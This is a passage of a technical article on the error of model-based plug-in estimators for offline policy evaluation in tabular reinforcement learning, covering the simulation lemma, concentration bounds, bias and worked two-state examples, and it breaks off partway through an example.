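# How the Error of Model-Based Offline Policy Evaluation Depends on States, Data and the Discount Horizon

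## The evaluation problem and the plug-in estimator

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action earns some reward and changes the situation for the next decision. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Offline policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a policy would earn from records of past decisions, without running the policy. It is useful when a trial run is dangerous, slow or expensive, as it often is in healthcare and autonomous driving. These are among the fields that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have in mind in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*.

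Model-based evaluation first estimates from the records how the environment responds to actions, then computes the reward the policy would receive in the estimated environment. The size of the error depends on how many states the environment has, how much data there is, and how far into the future rewards count.

### Decision processes and value functions

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, both finite. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 and moves the process to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they stay the same over time. This is called the "tabular" case because the rewards and probabilities can be stored in a table.

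A policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s). For a fixed policy, we can use these probabilities to average over the actions. Averaging P(s′|s,a) gives an S×S matrix of probabilities of moving from state to state, and averaging r(s,a) gives a vector of S rewards. From here on, P and r mean this matrix and vector unless they are written with an action, as in P(s′|s,a) and r(s,a).

What remains is to say what "how much the policy earns" means over an unlimited future. The convention is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value function V then lists, for every starting state, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

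V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, and a reward about 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one.

The value function satisfies a simple consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. In matrix form,

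V = r + γPV, and hence V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ < 1, because it equals the convergent series I + γP + γ²P² + …. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the process starts in s. So anyone who knows P and r can evaluate a policy by solving S linear equations, with no simulation at all.

Suppose, for example, that a machine has two states, working and broken, and the policy always runs it at full speed. A working machine earns 1 per step and keeps working after each step with probability 0.9, while a broken one earns 0 and stays broken. With γ = 0.9, the value of a working machine satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

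### The estimator

In practice nobody hands over P. The natural response is to estimate it by counting:

1. For each state-action pair (s,a), count how often it occurs in the data, and how often each next state s′ follows it.
2. Divide the second count by the first. The resulting frequencies P̂(s′|s,a), averaged over the policy's action probabilities, form the estimated matrix P̂.
3. Solve V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ r.

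Suppose the records cover 20 steps of the working machine, and it survived 17 of them. The estimated survival probability is 0.85, and the estimated value is 1/0.235, or about 4.26. An error of 0.05 in one probability causes an error of 1.0 in the value.

The procedure assumes that the reward function r is known. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* and remark that it can be relaxed considerably. The bounds in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning* (Pananjady and Wainwright, 2020), which allow noisy rewards, show why. The noise adds an error term that grows as 1/(1−γ), whereas the worst-case term from unknown transitions grows as 1/(1−γ) to the power 3/2, so for long horizons the transitions contribute more to the worst-case error.

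Here, "model-based estimator" and "plug-in estimator" both refer to V̂. "Model-based" describes the first stage, which estimates a model P̂ of the environment that one could reuse for a different policy, and "plug-in" describes the second, which substitutes P̂ for P in the Bellman equation.

Two well-known algorithms also compute the plug-in estimate, though neither appears to build a model. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) uses the discrepancy r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) for each recorded transition from s to s′. It describes states by numerical features and picks V so that the discrepancies, weighted by each feature, sum to zero. In the tabular case, every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The discrepancies must then average to zero at each state, so V(s) equals r(s) plus γ times the average of V over the observed next states. This is the Bellman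 equation with transition probabilities P̂. Boyan (1999), in *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning*, interpreted LSTD as a model-based technique, and Pananjady and Wainwright note that it is exactly equivalent to the plug-in estimator in the tabular case.

Fitted Q-evaluation approximates the plug-in value by repeated regression. It estimates the Q-function, the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The initial estimate is zero. Each round computes a target for every recorded transition (the reward plus γ times the current estimate at the next state) and fits a new Q-function to these targets by least squares. When the Q-function is stored as a table, the least-squares fit at a pair (s,a) is the mean of the targets recorded there, which is the reward plus γ times the average of the current estimate at the next state under P̂. So each round applies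 the Bellman equation of the estimated model once. After k rounds the result differs from the plug-in value by at most γ^k/(1−γ), which goes to zero as k grows.

With a finite number H of steps and no discounting, fitted Q-evaluation matches the plug-in estimator exactly after a finite number of rounds. Duan and Wang (2020) proved this in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* for all linear function classes, which include tables. The labels "model-based" and "model-free" are therefore less informative than they look. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduces fitted Q-evaluation as a basic model-free approach, but in a table it gives the same answer as the model-based method. An error bound for the plug-in estimator thus also applies to LSTD and to fitted Q-evaluation run to convergence.

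### Where the data come from, and what counts as error

The simplest source of data is a generative model, a simulator that independently samples a next state for any chosen state and action. The analyst can then draw n samples from every state-action pair, for a total of N = S·A·n. To evaluate a single policy fixed in advance, it is enough to draw n next states from each state under the policy's own actions, for a total of N = S·n.

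Logged trajectories come from some behaviour policy, usually not the one under evaluation, so their coverage (how often they visit the state-action pairs that the evaluated policy visits) may be poor. Transitions within one trajectory also depend on each other. On a small grid-world task, Hao and colleagues tried to reproduce the distribution of the evaluation error by resampling the data. Resampling whole episodes came close to the true distribution, while resampling single transitions, which ignores this dependence, gave an irregular and wrong one.

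Papers define n and N differently, and confusing the definitions can cause an error of a factor of S·A. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, write n for the number of samples per state-action pair. Chen and colleagues write N for the number of samples per state when they evaluate a policy. Duan and Wang write N for the total number of recorded transitions, and Wang and colleagues write n for the number of trajectories. All rates below use n for the number of samples per state-action pair and N for the total number of transitions. For a deterministic policy, the number of samples per state equals the number per pair, because only one pair per state matters.

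Most of the theory measures the error in the sup norm, the largest value of |V̂(s) − V(s)| over all states s, so a single badly estimated state is enough to make the error large. Pananjady and Wainwright choose this norm because methods that improve a policy step by step need values that are accurate everywhere. Duan and Wang, Hao and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues instead fix a distribution over starting states and estimate one number, the average of V under that distribution. The error in that number can never exceed the sup-norm error, and it can be much smaller if the policy seldom reaches the states with bad estimates.

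Evaluating a fixed policy is also a different task from learning a good one. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the learning task as finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable value from every state. The plug-in approach to learning is to compute and use the policy that is best in the estimated model. Zurek and Chen link the two tasks with an inequality in which the learned policy's shortfall is at most the sum of the evaluation error of the truly best policy, the evaluation error of the learned policy, and any error from solving the estimated model inexactly.

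The truly best policy is a fixed object, so an ordinary evaluation bound covers it. The learned policy came out of the same data that will now evaluate it, and a bound for a policy chosen in advance does not apply. That dependence is where most of the technical effort in the learning literature goes. (Estimating a robust value, the lowest value of a policy over a whole set of models, is a separate problem again.)

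### How to read a guarantee

Results in this area usually guarantee that, for any ε and δ, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, once n exceeds some expression in S, γ, ε and δ. The sample complexity is the smallest number of samples that secures such a guarantee. The decision process is fixed but unknown, and the guarantee has to hold whichever process it is. The expression therefore describes the worst case, and many processes need fewer samples.

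Solving the condition n ≥ C·log(S/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) for ε gives the smallest error it allows for a given n, √(C·log(S/δ)/((1−γ)³n)), where C is a constant. Halving ε requires four times as much data, and moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 at the same ε requires a thousand times as much. Raising the confidence requires comparatively little extra data, since cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 4.6 to the logarithm.

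The scale of the rewards also affects how strict a given ε is. With rewards in [0,1] and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so ε = 1 is one percent of the range. If we instead set ε to a fixed percentage of the range, ε grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and so does the required n, which for a fixed ε would grow with the cube of 1/(1−γ).

The notation O(·) hides a constant factor that does not depend on S, A, γ, ε or δ. Õ(·) also hides logarithmic factors. Neither is negligible in actual calculations. Chen and colleagues' evaluation bound contains log(S/(δ(1−γ))), while Pananjady and Wainwright's contains log(8S/δ), a difference that Õ notation hides. For S = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the first logarithm is about 14.5 and the second about 12.0. The constants can be far larger. Zurek and Chen's explicit bound has a factor of 37 in front of the square root, which becomes 37² = 1,369 in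 the sample size. Bounds like these are useful for learning how the error scales, but they are a poor guide to how much data to collect.

The central result, for rewards in [0,1], n independent samples per state and a fixed policy, is that with probability at least 1 − δ the plug-in estimator has sup-norm error of order

√( log(S/δ) / ((1−γ)³ n) ).

Pananjady and Wainwright proved this rate for γ ≥ 1/2 when n is at least a constant times log(8S/δ)/(1−γ)². Papers call this minimum sample size the burn-in, and the rate is not guaranteed below it. At the minimum, the error bound is of order 1/√(1−γ), or about 10 when γ = 0.99, so the theorem doesn't show whether fewer samples would be enough for an error of 30 on the scale of 0 to 100.

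Chen and colleagues cover every ε up to 1/(1−γ), but with the slightly larger logarithm. Zurek and Chen's theorem removes both restrictions. It concerns learning a policy, but a fixed policy amounts to a decision process with one action per state, so setting A = 1 gives an evaluation error of at most 37·√(log(16S/δ)/((1−γ)³n)) for every n.

The rate depends on S only through a logarithm, even though P has S(S−1) free entries and, when n is much smaller than S, most entries of P̂ are zero whatever the true probabilities are. The dependence on the horizon is also better than in the older arguments that Pananjady and Wainwright cite, which give an error proportional to 1/(1−γ)² rather than 1/(1−γ)^(3/2). At γ = 0.99, the older rate means ten times the error, or a hundred times the data for the same error.

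## How errors in the estimated model become errors in value

If the rewards are known, V̂ can differ from V only because P̂ differs from P. An exact formula gives the error V̂ − V, and both Chen and colleagues and Zurek and Chen start from it to derive their bounds.

### An exact formula for the error

The derivation takes four lines of algebra:

1. Rearranging the Bellman equation V = r + γPV gives r = (I − γP)V.
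2. Putting this r into V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ r gives V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹(I − γP)V.
3. A matrix times its inverse is the identity matrix, so V = (I − γP̂)⁻¹(I − γP̂)V.
4. Subtracting line 3 from line 2 gives V̂ − V = (I − γP̂)⁻¹[(I − γP) − (I − γP̂)]V. Inside the square brackets the two I's cancel, which leaves γP̂ − γP.

The result, often called the simulation lemma, is

V̂ − V = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) V.

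Nothing here is approximate. The formula holds for any P̂ whose rows are probability distributions, however far they are from the truth.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector (P̂ − P)V has one entry per state. The entry at s is the average of V over the next state under P̂, minus the same average under P. This is the one-step prediction error we would make if we knew the true value of every state but used the estimated probabilities for a single step. The factor γ appears because the next state is one step away. The entries of (I − γP̂)⁻¹ are the expected discounted visits in the estimated model, so multiplying by this matrix adds up the one-step errors along the paths that the policy takes in that model.

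There is another way to see this. Subtracting V = r + γPV from V̂ = r + γP̂V̂, then adding and subtracting γP̂V, gives

V̂ − V = γ(P̂ − P)V + γP̂(V̂ − V).

This is a Bellman equation for the estimated model, with γ(P̂ − P)V in place of the reward. The error is therefore a value function whose rewards are the discounted one-step errors. These can be positive or negative, so an overestimate in one state can cancel an underestimate in another.

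### The two-state chain

The machine from the previous section, with its survival probability of 0.9 replaced by a general p, is the smallest useful example. State 1 (working) pays 1 per step. The process stays there with probability p and otherwise moves to state 2 (broken), which pays 0 and which it never leaves. Hence V(2) = 0 and

V(1) = 1/(1 − γp).

Every recorded transition from state 2 leads back to state 2, so p is the only number that the data can get wrong.

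Take γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, and suppose the estimate is p̂ = 0.88. The true value of state 1 is 5.263, as before, and the plug-in value is 1/0.208 = 4.808, an error of −0.455. The one-step error is (p̂ − p)V(1) = −0.02 × 5.263 = −0.1053 at state 1 and zero at state 2. In the estimated model, the expected discounted number of visits to state 1 is 1/(1 − γp̂) = 4.808. The formula therefore gives 0.9 × 4.808 × (−0.1053) = −0.455, which matches the error computed directly.

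Written out for any p and p̂, the error in this chain is γ·V̂(1)·V(1)·(p̂ − p). When p̂ is close to p, V̂(1) is close to V(1), which suggests the first-order approximation

V̂(1) − V(1) ≈ γ V(1)² (p̂ − p).

Here the approximation gives 0.9 × 27.70 × (−0.02) = −0.499, which is about 9.5 percent larger in magnitude than the true error. The approximation gets less accurate as p̂ moves further from p. It gives −1.247 for p̂ = 0.85 and +1.247 for p̂ = 0.95, while the true errors are −1.008 and +1.633. Overestimating p therefore causes a larger error in value than underestimating it by the same amount. As a result, the plug-in value of state 1 is slightly too high on average, even though the observed frequency p̂ is correct on average.

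For a general process, the first-order approximation replaces P̂ by P inside the inverse:

V̂ − V ≈ γ (I − γP)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) V.

The right-hand side is linear in P̂, which makes it much easier to analyse. To find what it leaves out, we can apply the same algebra to the difference between the two inverses. The missing term is

γ² (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) (I − γP)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) V.

Since P̂ − P appears twice in this term, halving the model error cuts the term to roughly a quarter. In the example with p̂ = 0.88, the term equals +0.043, which is the gap between −0.499 and −0.455 up to rounding. Chen and colleagues use the linear approximation to explain their sharp bound, but note that it is reliable only for very large samples. Their proof must also control the term it omits.

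### The crude bound and its two horizon factors

Two properties of (I − γP̂)⁻¹ turn the formula into a bound. Its entries are nonnegative, because they are expected numbers of visits, and each of its rows sums to 1/(1−γ). To derive the row sums, let **1** be the vector of ones. The rows of P̂ sum to 1, so P̂**1** = **1** and (I − γP̂)**1** = (1−γ)**1**. Multiplying both sides by the inverse and dividing by 1−γ gives (I − γP̂)⁻¹**1** = **1**/(1−γ).

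The discounted visits add up to the effective horizon whatever P̂ is. In the example, there are 4.81 visits to state 1 and 5.19 to state 2, for a total of 10.

The error at any state is therefore γ/(1−γ) times a weighted average of one-step errors. An average can't exceed the largest of its terms, so

max over s of |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γ/(1−γ) × max over s of |((P̂ − P)V)(s)|.

Jamieson derives the same bound for the Q-function in the lecture slides *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*. In the two-state example, the bound is 9 × 0.1053 = 0.947, about twice the actual error. It treats all ten discounted steps as spent in state 1, but in the estimated model fewer than five are.

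The bound is sometimes exact, though. Suppose the machine survived every recorded step, so that p̂ = 1. (With p = 0.9 and 20 recorded steps, this happens about 12 percent of the time.) The estimated chain then never leaves state 1, the plug-in value is 10, and the error is 4.737. The one-step error is 0.1 × 5.263, and the bound is nine times that, which is also 4.737. So no smaller multiple of the largest one-step error is a valid bound for every pair of models.

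The accumulation of errors along a path accounts for one factor of 1/(1−γ). A second comes from the size of V, which can itself be as large as 1/(1−γ). Suppose we know only that each row of P̂ is close to the corresponding row of P, in the sense that the absolute differences in a row add up to at most ε_P. Turning one row into the other means moving at most ε_P/2 of probability from some next states to others. This changes the average of V by at most ε_P/2 times the span of V, the gap between its largest and smallest values. With rewards in [0,1] the span is at most 1/(1−γ), and the crude bound becomes

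max over s of |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γ ε_P / (2(1−γ)²).

For the same ε_P, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 110. A sharper analysis of sampling errors treats the two horizon factors together, which reduces their combined power from 2 to the 3/2 in the central rate. The error from noisy rewards equals (I − γP̂)⁻¹(r̂ − r), where r̂ is the estimated reward vector. It has only one horizon factor because no value function multiplies r̂ − r.

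For long horizons, the bound with (1−γ)² can be absurdly large. With γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.1 it allows an error of 495, although every value lies between 0 and 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the way the usual proof adds up errors. At every step it allows another ε_P/2 of probability to go astray, and after enough steps more than all of the probability has done so. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two state distributions still overlap. After t steps they share at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t of their probability, which gives the bound

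1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

In the same example, this bound is 83.2. It is the best possible bound for a given ε_P because a two-state chain attains it. In the true chain the process never leaves state 1, and in the estimated chain it leaves with probability ε_P/2. The older bound is the linear approximation to this one near ε_P = 0, so the improvement is small when the model is accurate. For γ = 0.9, p = 0.9 and p̂ = 0.88, the absolute differences in the first row add up to 0.04. The older bound is then 1.80 and the new one is 1.53, which is more than three times the true error of 0.455.

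### Kearns and Singh's original lemma

The name "simulation lemma" comes from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), where it refers to an inequality rather than the exact formula. They were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, and needed to know how many visits to a state make the estimated model reliable there.

Their lemma states that if every estimated transition probability and expected reward is within some α of the truth, then the estimated value of every policy from every state is within ε of the truth. The proof considers paths of T steps, where T is the effective horizon times a logarithmic factor. It first sets aside paths that use a very improbable transition, since together they contribute little to the value. On the remaining paths, α is small compared with each transition probability, so an error of that size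 changes the probability of the whole path only by a factor close to 1.

This argument requires many samples. For rewards in [0,1], it needs α to be of order (ε/(S·T²))². Estimating probabilities that accurately takes on the order of (S·T²/ε)⁴ samples per state-action pair, leaving aside factors for reward noise and confidence. Halving ε therefore requires sixteen times as much data, compared with four times as much under the central rate for one fixed policy. The number of samples also grows with the fourth power of S instead of its logarithm. The lemma was still sufficient for Kearns and Singh, who wanted a guarantee for all policies at once with a number of samples polynomial in S, T and 1/ε.

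Later versions of the simulation lemma changed both the condition and the conclusion. Lobel and Parr write that Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the condition on single entries with one on whole rows in 2003. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a version that has to hold only for the policy being evaluated. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, uses the name "simulation lemma" for the exact formula, written for the Q-function, and Zurek and Chen also use the name in this sense. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) still uses it in the older sense, for an inequality with a condition on rows.

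### Which errors in the model matter

Bounds that depend on ε_P are uninformative when there are fewer samples per state than possible next states, because the rows of P̂ can then be almost completely wrong. The value estimate can still be good because P̂ − P appears in the exact formula only multiplied by V. The S errors in each row therefore affect the estimate only through a single number, the one-step error at that state.

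Suppose a state leads to 1,000 possible next states with equal probability, and all of them have value 5. If ten samples land in ten different states, the estimated model assigns probability 0.1 to each of those states and zero to the other 990. The absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities add up to 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. For γ = 0.9, the row-based bound with ε_P = 1.98 is 89, although values range only from 0 to 10. Yet the one-step error is zero, because the average of V is 5 under both distributions. If half of the next states instead have value 4 and half have value 6, the one-step error depends only on the total probability that the estimated model assigns to the states with value 6.

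Adding a constant to every entry of V does not change (P̂ − P)V, because each row of P̂ and P sums to 1. Zurek and Chen use this to replace the size of V with its span in their bounds, which tightens the bounds when all states have high but similar values.

However, whether an error is harmless depends on V, which depends on the policy and the rewards. If the rewards change so that the 1,000 next states no longer have equal values, the same P̂ may give a bad estimate. This limits the benefit of reusing an estimated model for a different policy.

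A large one-step error also has little effect on the value of a starting state if the policy rarely reaches the state with the error from there. Some versions of the lemma account for this by averaging the errors instead of taking the largest. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages them over the states that the policy visits in the estimated model. Liu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, average squared errors over the policy's visits in the true process, which runs for a finite number of steps. They point out that fitting a model to logged data makes it accurate where the behaviour policy went, which may not be where the evaluated policy would go.

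Averaging over the true process is possible because the formula has a mirror image. Exchanging the roles of the two models in the derivation gives

V̂ − V = γ (I − γP)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) V̂.

*Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states its simulation lemma in this form, averaged over starting states. In the two-state chain both versions reduce to γ·V̂(1)·V(1)·(p̂ − p), but they differ statistically. The mirrored version counts visits in the true process, but it multiplies P̂ − P by V̂, which comes from the same data as P̂. The original version multiplies by V, which doesn't depend on the data, so with independent samples from a simulator, its one-step error at a state is the difference between the average of n independent draws and their expected value.

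## Why the error falls as the inverse square root of the data

In the formula V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V, each row of the inverse sums to 1/(1−γ) regardless of the data. The one-step errors (P̂ − P)V therefore determine how fast the error shrinks.

### One state

Suppose a simulator returns n independent next states X₁, …, Xₙ from state s. Row s of P̂ gives every state its share of these draws, so the average of V under P̂ is

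(P̂V)(s) = ( V(X₁) + … + V(Xₙ) ) / n.

Since V doesn't depend on the data, the n terms are independent draws of the next state's value, which has mean (PV)(s) and variance σ²(s). Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance nσ²(s), and the average has variance σ²(s)/n and standard deviation σ(s)/√n. Errors in individual draws partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only as √n, and dividing by n leaves an error proportional to 1/√n.

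For the machine from the earlier sections (γ = p = 0.9), the value of the next state is 5.263 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Its standard deviation is 5.263 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 1.579. The one-step error then has a standard deviation of 0.158 with 100 recorded steps and 0.079 with 400.

### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

A standard deviation describes the typical size of an error, but a guarantee requires a bound that the error exceeds with probability at most δ. The central limit theorem gives an approximate bound for large n, based on the normal distribution. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities give bounds that hold for every n.

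Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range. If each draw lies in an interval of length b, the average of n independent draws misses its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|average − mean| ≤ b √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

In our case b is at most the span of V. Bernstein's inequality also uses the standard deviation σ of a single draw:

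|average − mean| ≤ σ √( 2 log(2/δ) / n ) + 2b log(2/δ) / (3n).

A quantity confined to an interval of length b has a standard deviation of at most b/2, which it reaches when it takes each endpoint with probability 1/2. With σ = b/2, the square-root term in Bernstein's bound equals Hoeffding's bound. So Hoeffding's inequality in effect uses the largest possible variance. Bernstein's improves on it when the variance is smaller, but it has an extra 1/n term. That term is necessary because a quantity with a tiny variance can still, on rare occasions, take a very large value.

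For the machine, σ is 0.3b. With δ = 0.05 and n = 100, Hoeffding's bound on the one-step error is 0.715 and Bernstein's is 0.558, of which 0.129 comes from the 1/n term. At n = 400, the bounds are 0.357 and 0.247. Hoeffding's bound halves, and Bernstein's shrinks slightly more because its 1/n term falls to a quarter. Both bounds are conservative, because at n = 100 the one-step error exceeds two standard deviations, or 0.32, only about 5 percent of the time.

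### From one step to the value

The crude bound from the previous section limits the error in value to γ/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error, for any P̂. If every one-step error is at most some constant divided by √n, the same is true of the error in value, with a larger constant. The one-step bound has to hold at all S states at once, which costs only a logarithm, as the next section shows. With Hoeffding's inequality and rewards in [0,1], the result is

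max over s of |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × √( log(2S/δ) / (2n) ).

This already has the right dependence on n, but the constant is too large. In the machine example only state 1 is random, so we can multiply Hoeffding's 0.715 by γ/(1−γ) = 9, which gives a bound of 6.4 at n = 100, although V̂(1) always lies between 1 and 10.

The first-order approximation leads to a more realistic figure, because its weights on the one-step errors are fixed numbers, the entries w(s,s′) of (I − γP)⁻¹. One-step errors at different states are independent, so their variances add:

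variance of V̂(s) ≈ (γ²/n) × sum over s′ of w(s,s′)² σ²(s′).

For the machine, the standard deviation is 0.9 × 5.263 × 1.579/√n = 7.48/√n. The true value is 5.26, and the standard deviation is about 0.75 at n = 100 and 0.37 at n = 400. With the 20 recorded steps of the opening example it is roughly 1.7, so the error of 1.0 there was not unusual.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derived a more general formula that allows noisy rewards and a different number of samples in each state. When rewards are known, it divides each state's term by the number of samples from that state instead of by a common n. They call this variance "parametric" to distinguish it from the randomness of a single run. For a firm with a million customers, the randomness in each customer's behavior mostly averages out, but an error in the estimated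 transition probabilities affects the forecast for all of them.

### Why the estimate is biased

As the two-state chain illustrates, V̂ is usually biased even though P̂ is correct on average. Mannor and colleagues attribute the bias to the matrix inverse, which makes V̂ a nonlinear function of P̂.

For the machine, the errors are −1.008 at p̂ = 0.85 and +1.633 at p̂ = 0.95, and their average is +0.31. At p̂ = 0.875 and p̂ = 0.925, the errors are −0.557 and +0.707, and their average is +0.075. Halving the deviation in p̂ roughly halved each error and cut the average to about a quarter.

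This is why the bias vanishes faster than the noise. It depends on the squared deviation of p̂, whose mean is p(1−p)/n, while the noise depends on the deviation itself. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

bias ≈ γ² V(1)³ p(1−p)/n = 10.6/n,

or about 0.11 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 400. At n = 100 the noise is seven times as large, and the bias accounts for only 2 percent of the mean squared error.

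For a general process, the first-order approximation averages to zero because P̂ is correct on average. The term it omits contains P̂ − P twice. Since sampling errors at different states are independent, only products of errors from the same state remain after averaging. Such a product arises only when the process returns to a state or stays there, and uses the same wrong probabilities again. If the number of samples per state is fixed and the process never returns to a state whose next step is random, the plug-in estimate is unbiased.

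The bias is positive when the next states that lead back to the current state are also the valuable ones, as they are for the working machine. If broken machines earned 1 and working ones earned nothing, V(1) would be 10 − 1/(1 − γp), and the bias would be −10.6/n.

Mannor and colleagues proved that the bias is of order 1/n when the sample sizes of all states grow together, and that the ratio of standard deviation to bias grows at least as fast as √n. They tested their formulas on the records of a mail-order clothing company with 1.72 million customers. The model had 64 states, defined by how recently a customer had bought something, how many items they had bought, and the average price of those items. They split 164 million recorded transitions into 250 equal parts, computed a plug-in estimate from each, and treated the estimate from all the data as the truth.

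With γ = 0.98, the true value averaged over states was $28.54. The mean of the 250 estimates was $28.65, and their standard deviation was $0.97. The 11-cent difference was not statistically significant.

Longer horizons increased the bias more than the standard deviation. When the data was split into parts of about 1.6 million transitions each, the average size of the bias rose from 0.12 percent of the true value at γ = 0.5 to 2.38 percent at γ = 0.996, while the standard deviation rose from 3.57 to 5.26 percent. The formulas also became less accurate. An interval of one estimated standard deviation on either side of the estimate should contain the true value about 68 percent of the time. It did so 68.8 percent of the time at γ = 0.98 but 63.0 percent at γ = 0.996.

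The analysis so far assumes a policy fixed in advance. Choosing a policy because its estimated value is high creates a much larger bias. Suppose two actions both have a true average reward of zero, and we estimate each average from n rewards with standard deviation 1. The larger of the two estimates has a mean of about 0.56/√n, so this bias shrinks at the same rate as the noise. When Mannor and colleagues optimised the mailing policy on about 1.6 million transitions at γ = 0.98, estimating its value from the same data gave a figure that was too high by an average of 6.3 percent of the best achievable value. For the company's existing policy, with about as much data, the bias was 0.42 percent. Evaluating the chosen policy on data not used to choose it removes the selection bias.

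### When the error does not follow the square root

If transitions are deterministic, a single sample per state reveals them and the error is zero from then on.

With very few samples, the error can fall more slowly than 1/√n. After one recorded step of the machine, p̂ is either 1 or 0, and the average absolute error in V(1) is 4.69. After five steps, the probability that the machine has survived every step is 0.59, and if it has, the plug-in value is still 10 and the error is still 4.74. Over all possible outcomes, the average absolute error after five steps is 3.61. This is smaller than the one-step average by a factor of 1.3, while the square-root rule predicts a factor of 2.2.

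Rare transitions to very good or very bad states prolong this phase. Suppose a state leads to a very good state with probability 0.001. About 90 percent of the time, 100 samples contain no such transition, so going from 50 to 100 samples usually leaves the estimated probability at zero. If the transition does appear in the 100 samples, the estimate jumps to at least 0.01, ten times the true value. The standard deviation of the one-step average is still exactly σ(s)/√n, but it no longer describes a typical error.

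### Pananjady and Wainwright's bound

A bound for individual processes should reflect all of this: a small error where transitions are nearly deterministic, and an allowance for rare events. Pananjady and Wainwright proved such a bound for the plug-in estimator. Write L for log(8S/δ). When the rewards are known, their Theorem 1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sup-norm error is at most

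c·[ γ √(L/n) × max over s of ((I − γP)⁻¹σ)(s) + γ L span(V) / ((1−γ) n) ],

provided that n ≥ c′γ²L/(1−γ)². Here c and c′ are constants that are the same for all processes, and the theorem doesn't give their numerical values.

The two terms have the same form as those in Bernstein's inequality. The variance term sums the standard deviations σ(s′) over the discounted visits of the true process. It can exceed the actual standard deviation of V̂ because it does not account for errors at different states partly cancelling. In the machine example only one state contributes, and the variance term is 7.48·√(L/n), with the same 7.48 as before. The span term is 47.4·L/n. The two terms are equal at n = 40L, or about 230 samples for S = 2 and δ = 0.05, and the variance term is larger beyond that.

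The rate for bounded rewards follows from this theorem, but the error is smaller for many processes because their possible next states differ little in value. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020) proved lower bounds on the error that also depend on the individual process rather than only on the worst one.

A second version of the theorem replaces P, σ and V in the bound with their estimates. In principle, an analyst could compute this bound from the data to check whether V̂ is accurate enough, but its constants are unspecified, so the analyst can't get an actual number.

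The proof of this second version shows one reason for the minimum sample size. Estimating σ from P̂ and V̂ adds an error proportional to V̂ − V. The unknown error V̂ − V therefore appears on both sides of the inequality, with a multiplier of order √(L/n)/(1−γ) on the right. Once n is large enough that this multiplier is below 1/2, we can move that term to the left and solve for the error.

For S = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the requirement is about 117,000 samples per state, times the unknown c′. Chen and colleagues describe such large requirements as a common weakness of the earlier literature, much of which could prove sharp guarantees only above an enormous sample size.

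Pananjady and Wainwright say that some such minimum on n is unavoidable when the rewards are noisy. Even if we know the transitions exactly, reward noise of fixed size causes an error of order 1/((1−γ)√n), which falls below a constant only when n exceeds the order of 1/(1−γ)². They suspected that a weaker condition would be enough when the rewards are known. Zurek and Chen later confirmed this for the worst-case rate with a bound that holds for every n.

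### An example where the span term dominates

The span term reflects errors that the plug-in estimator actually makes, not just an artefact of the proof. Pananjady and Wainwright demonstrate these errors with an example built from many copies of a three-state process. The start state leads with a tiny probability q to a state that gives a fixed reward forever, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward forever. With S states in total, there are S/3 copies, and q = 10/(nS).

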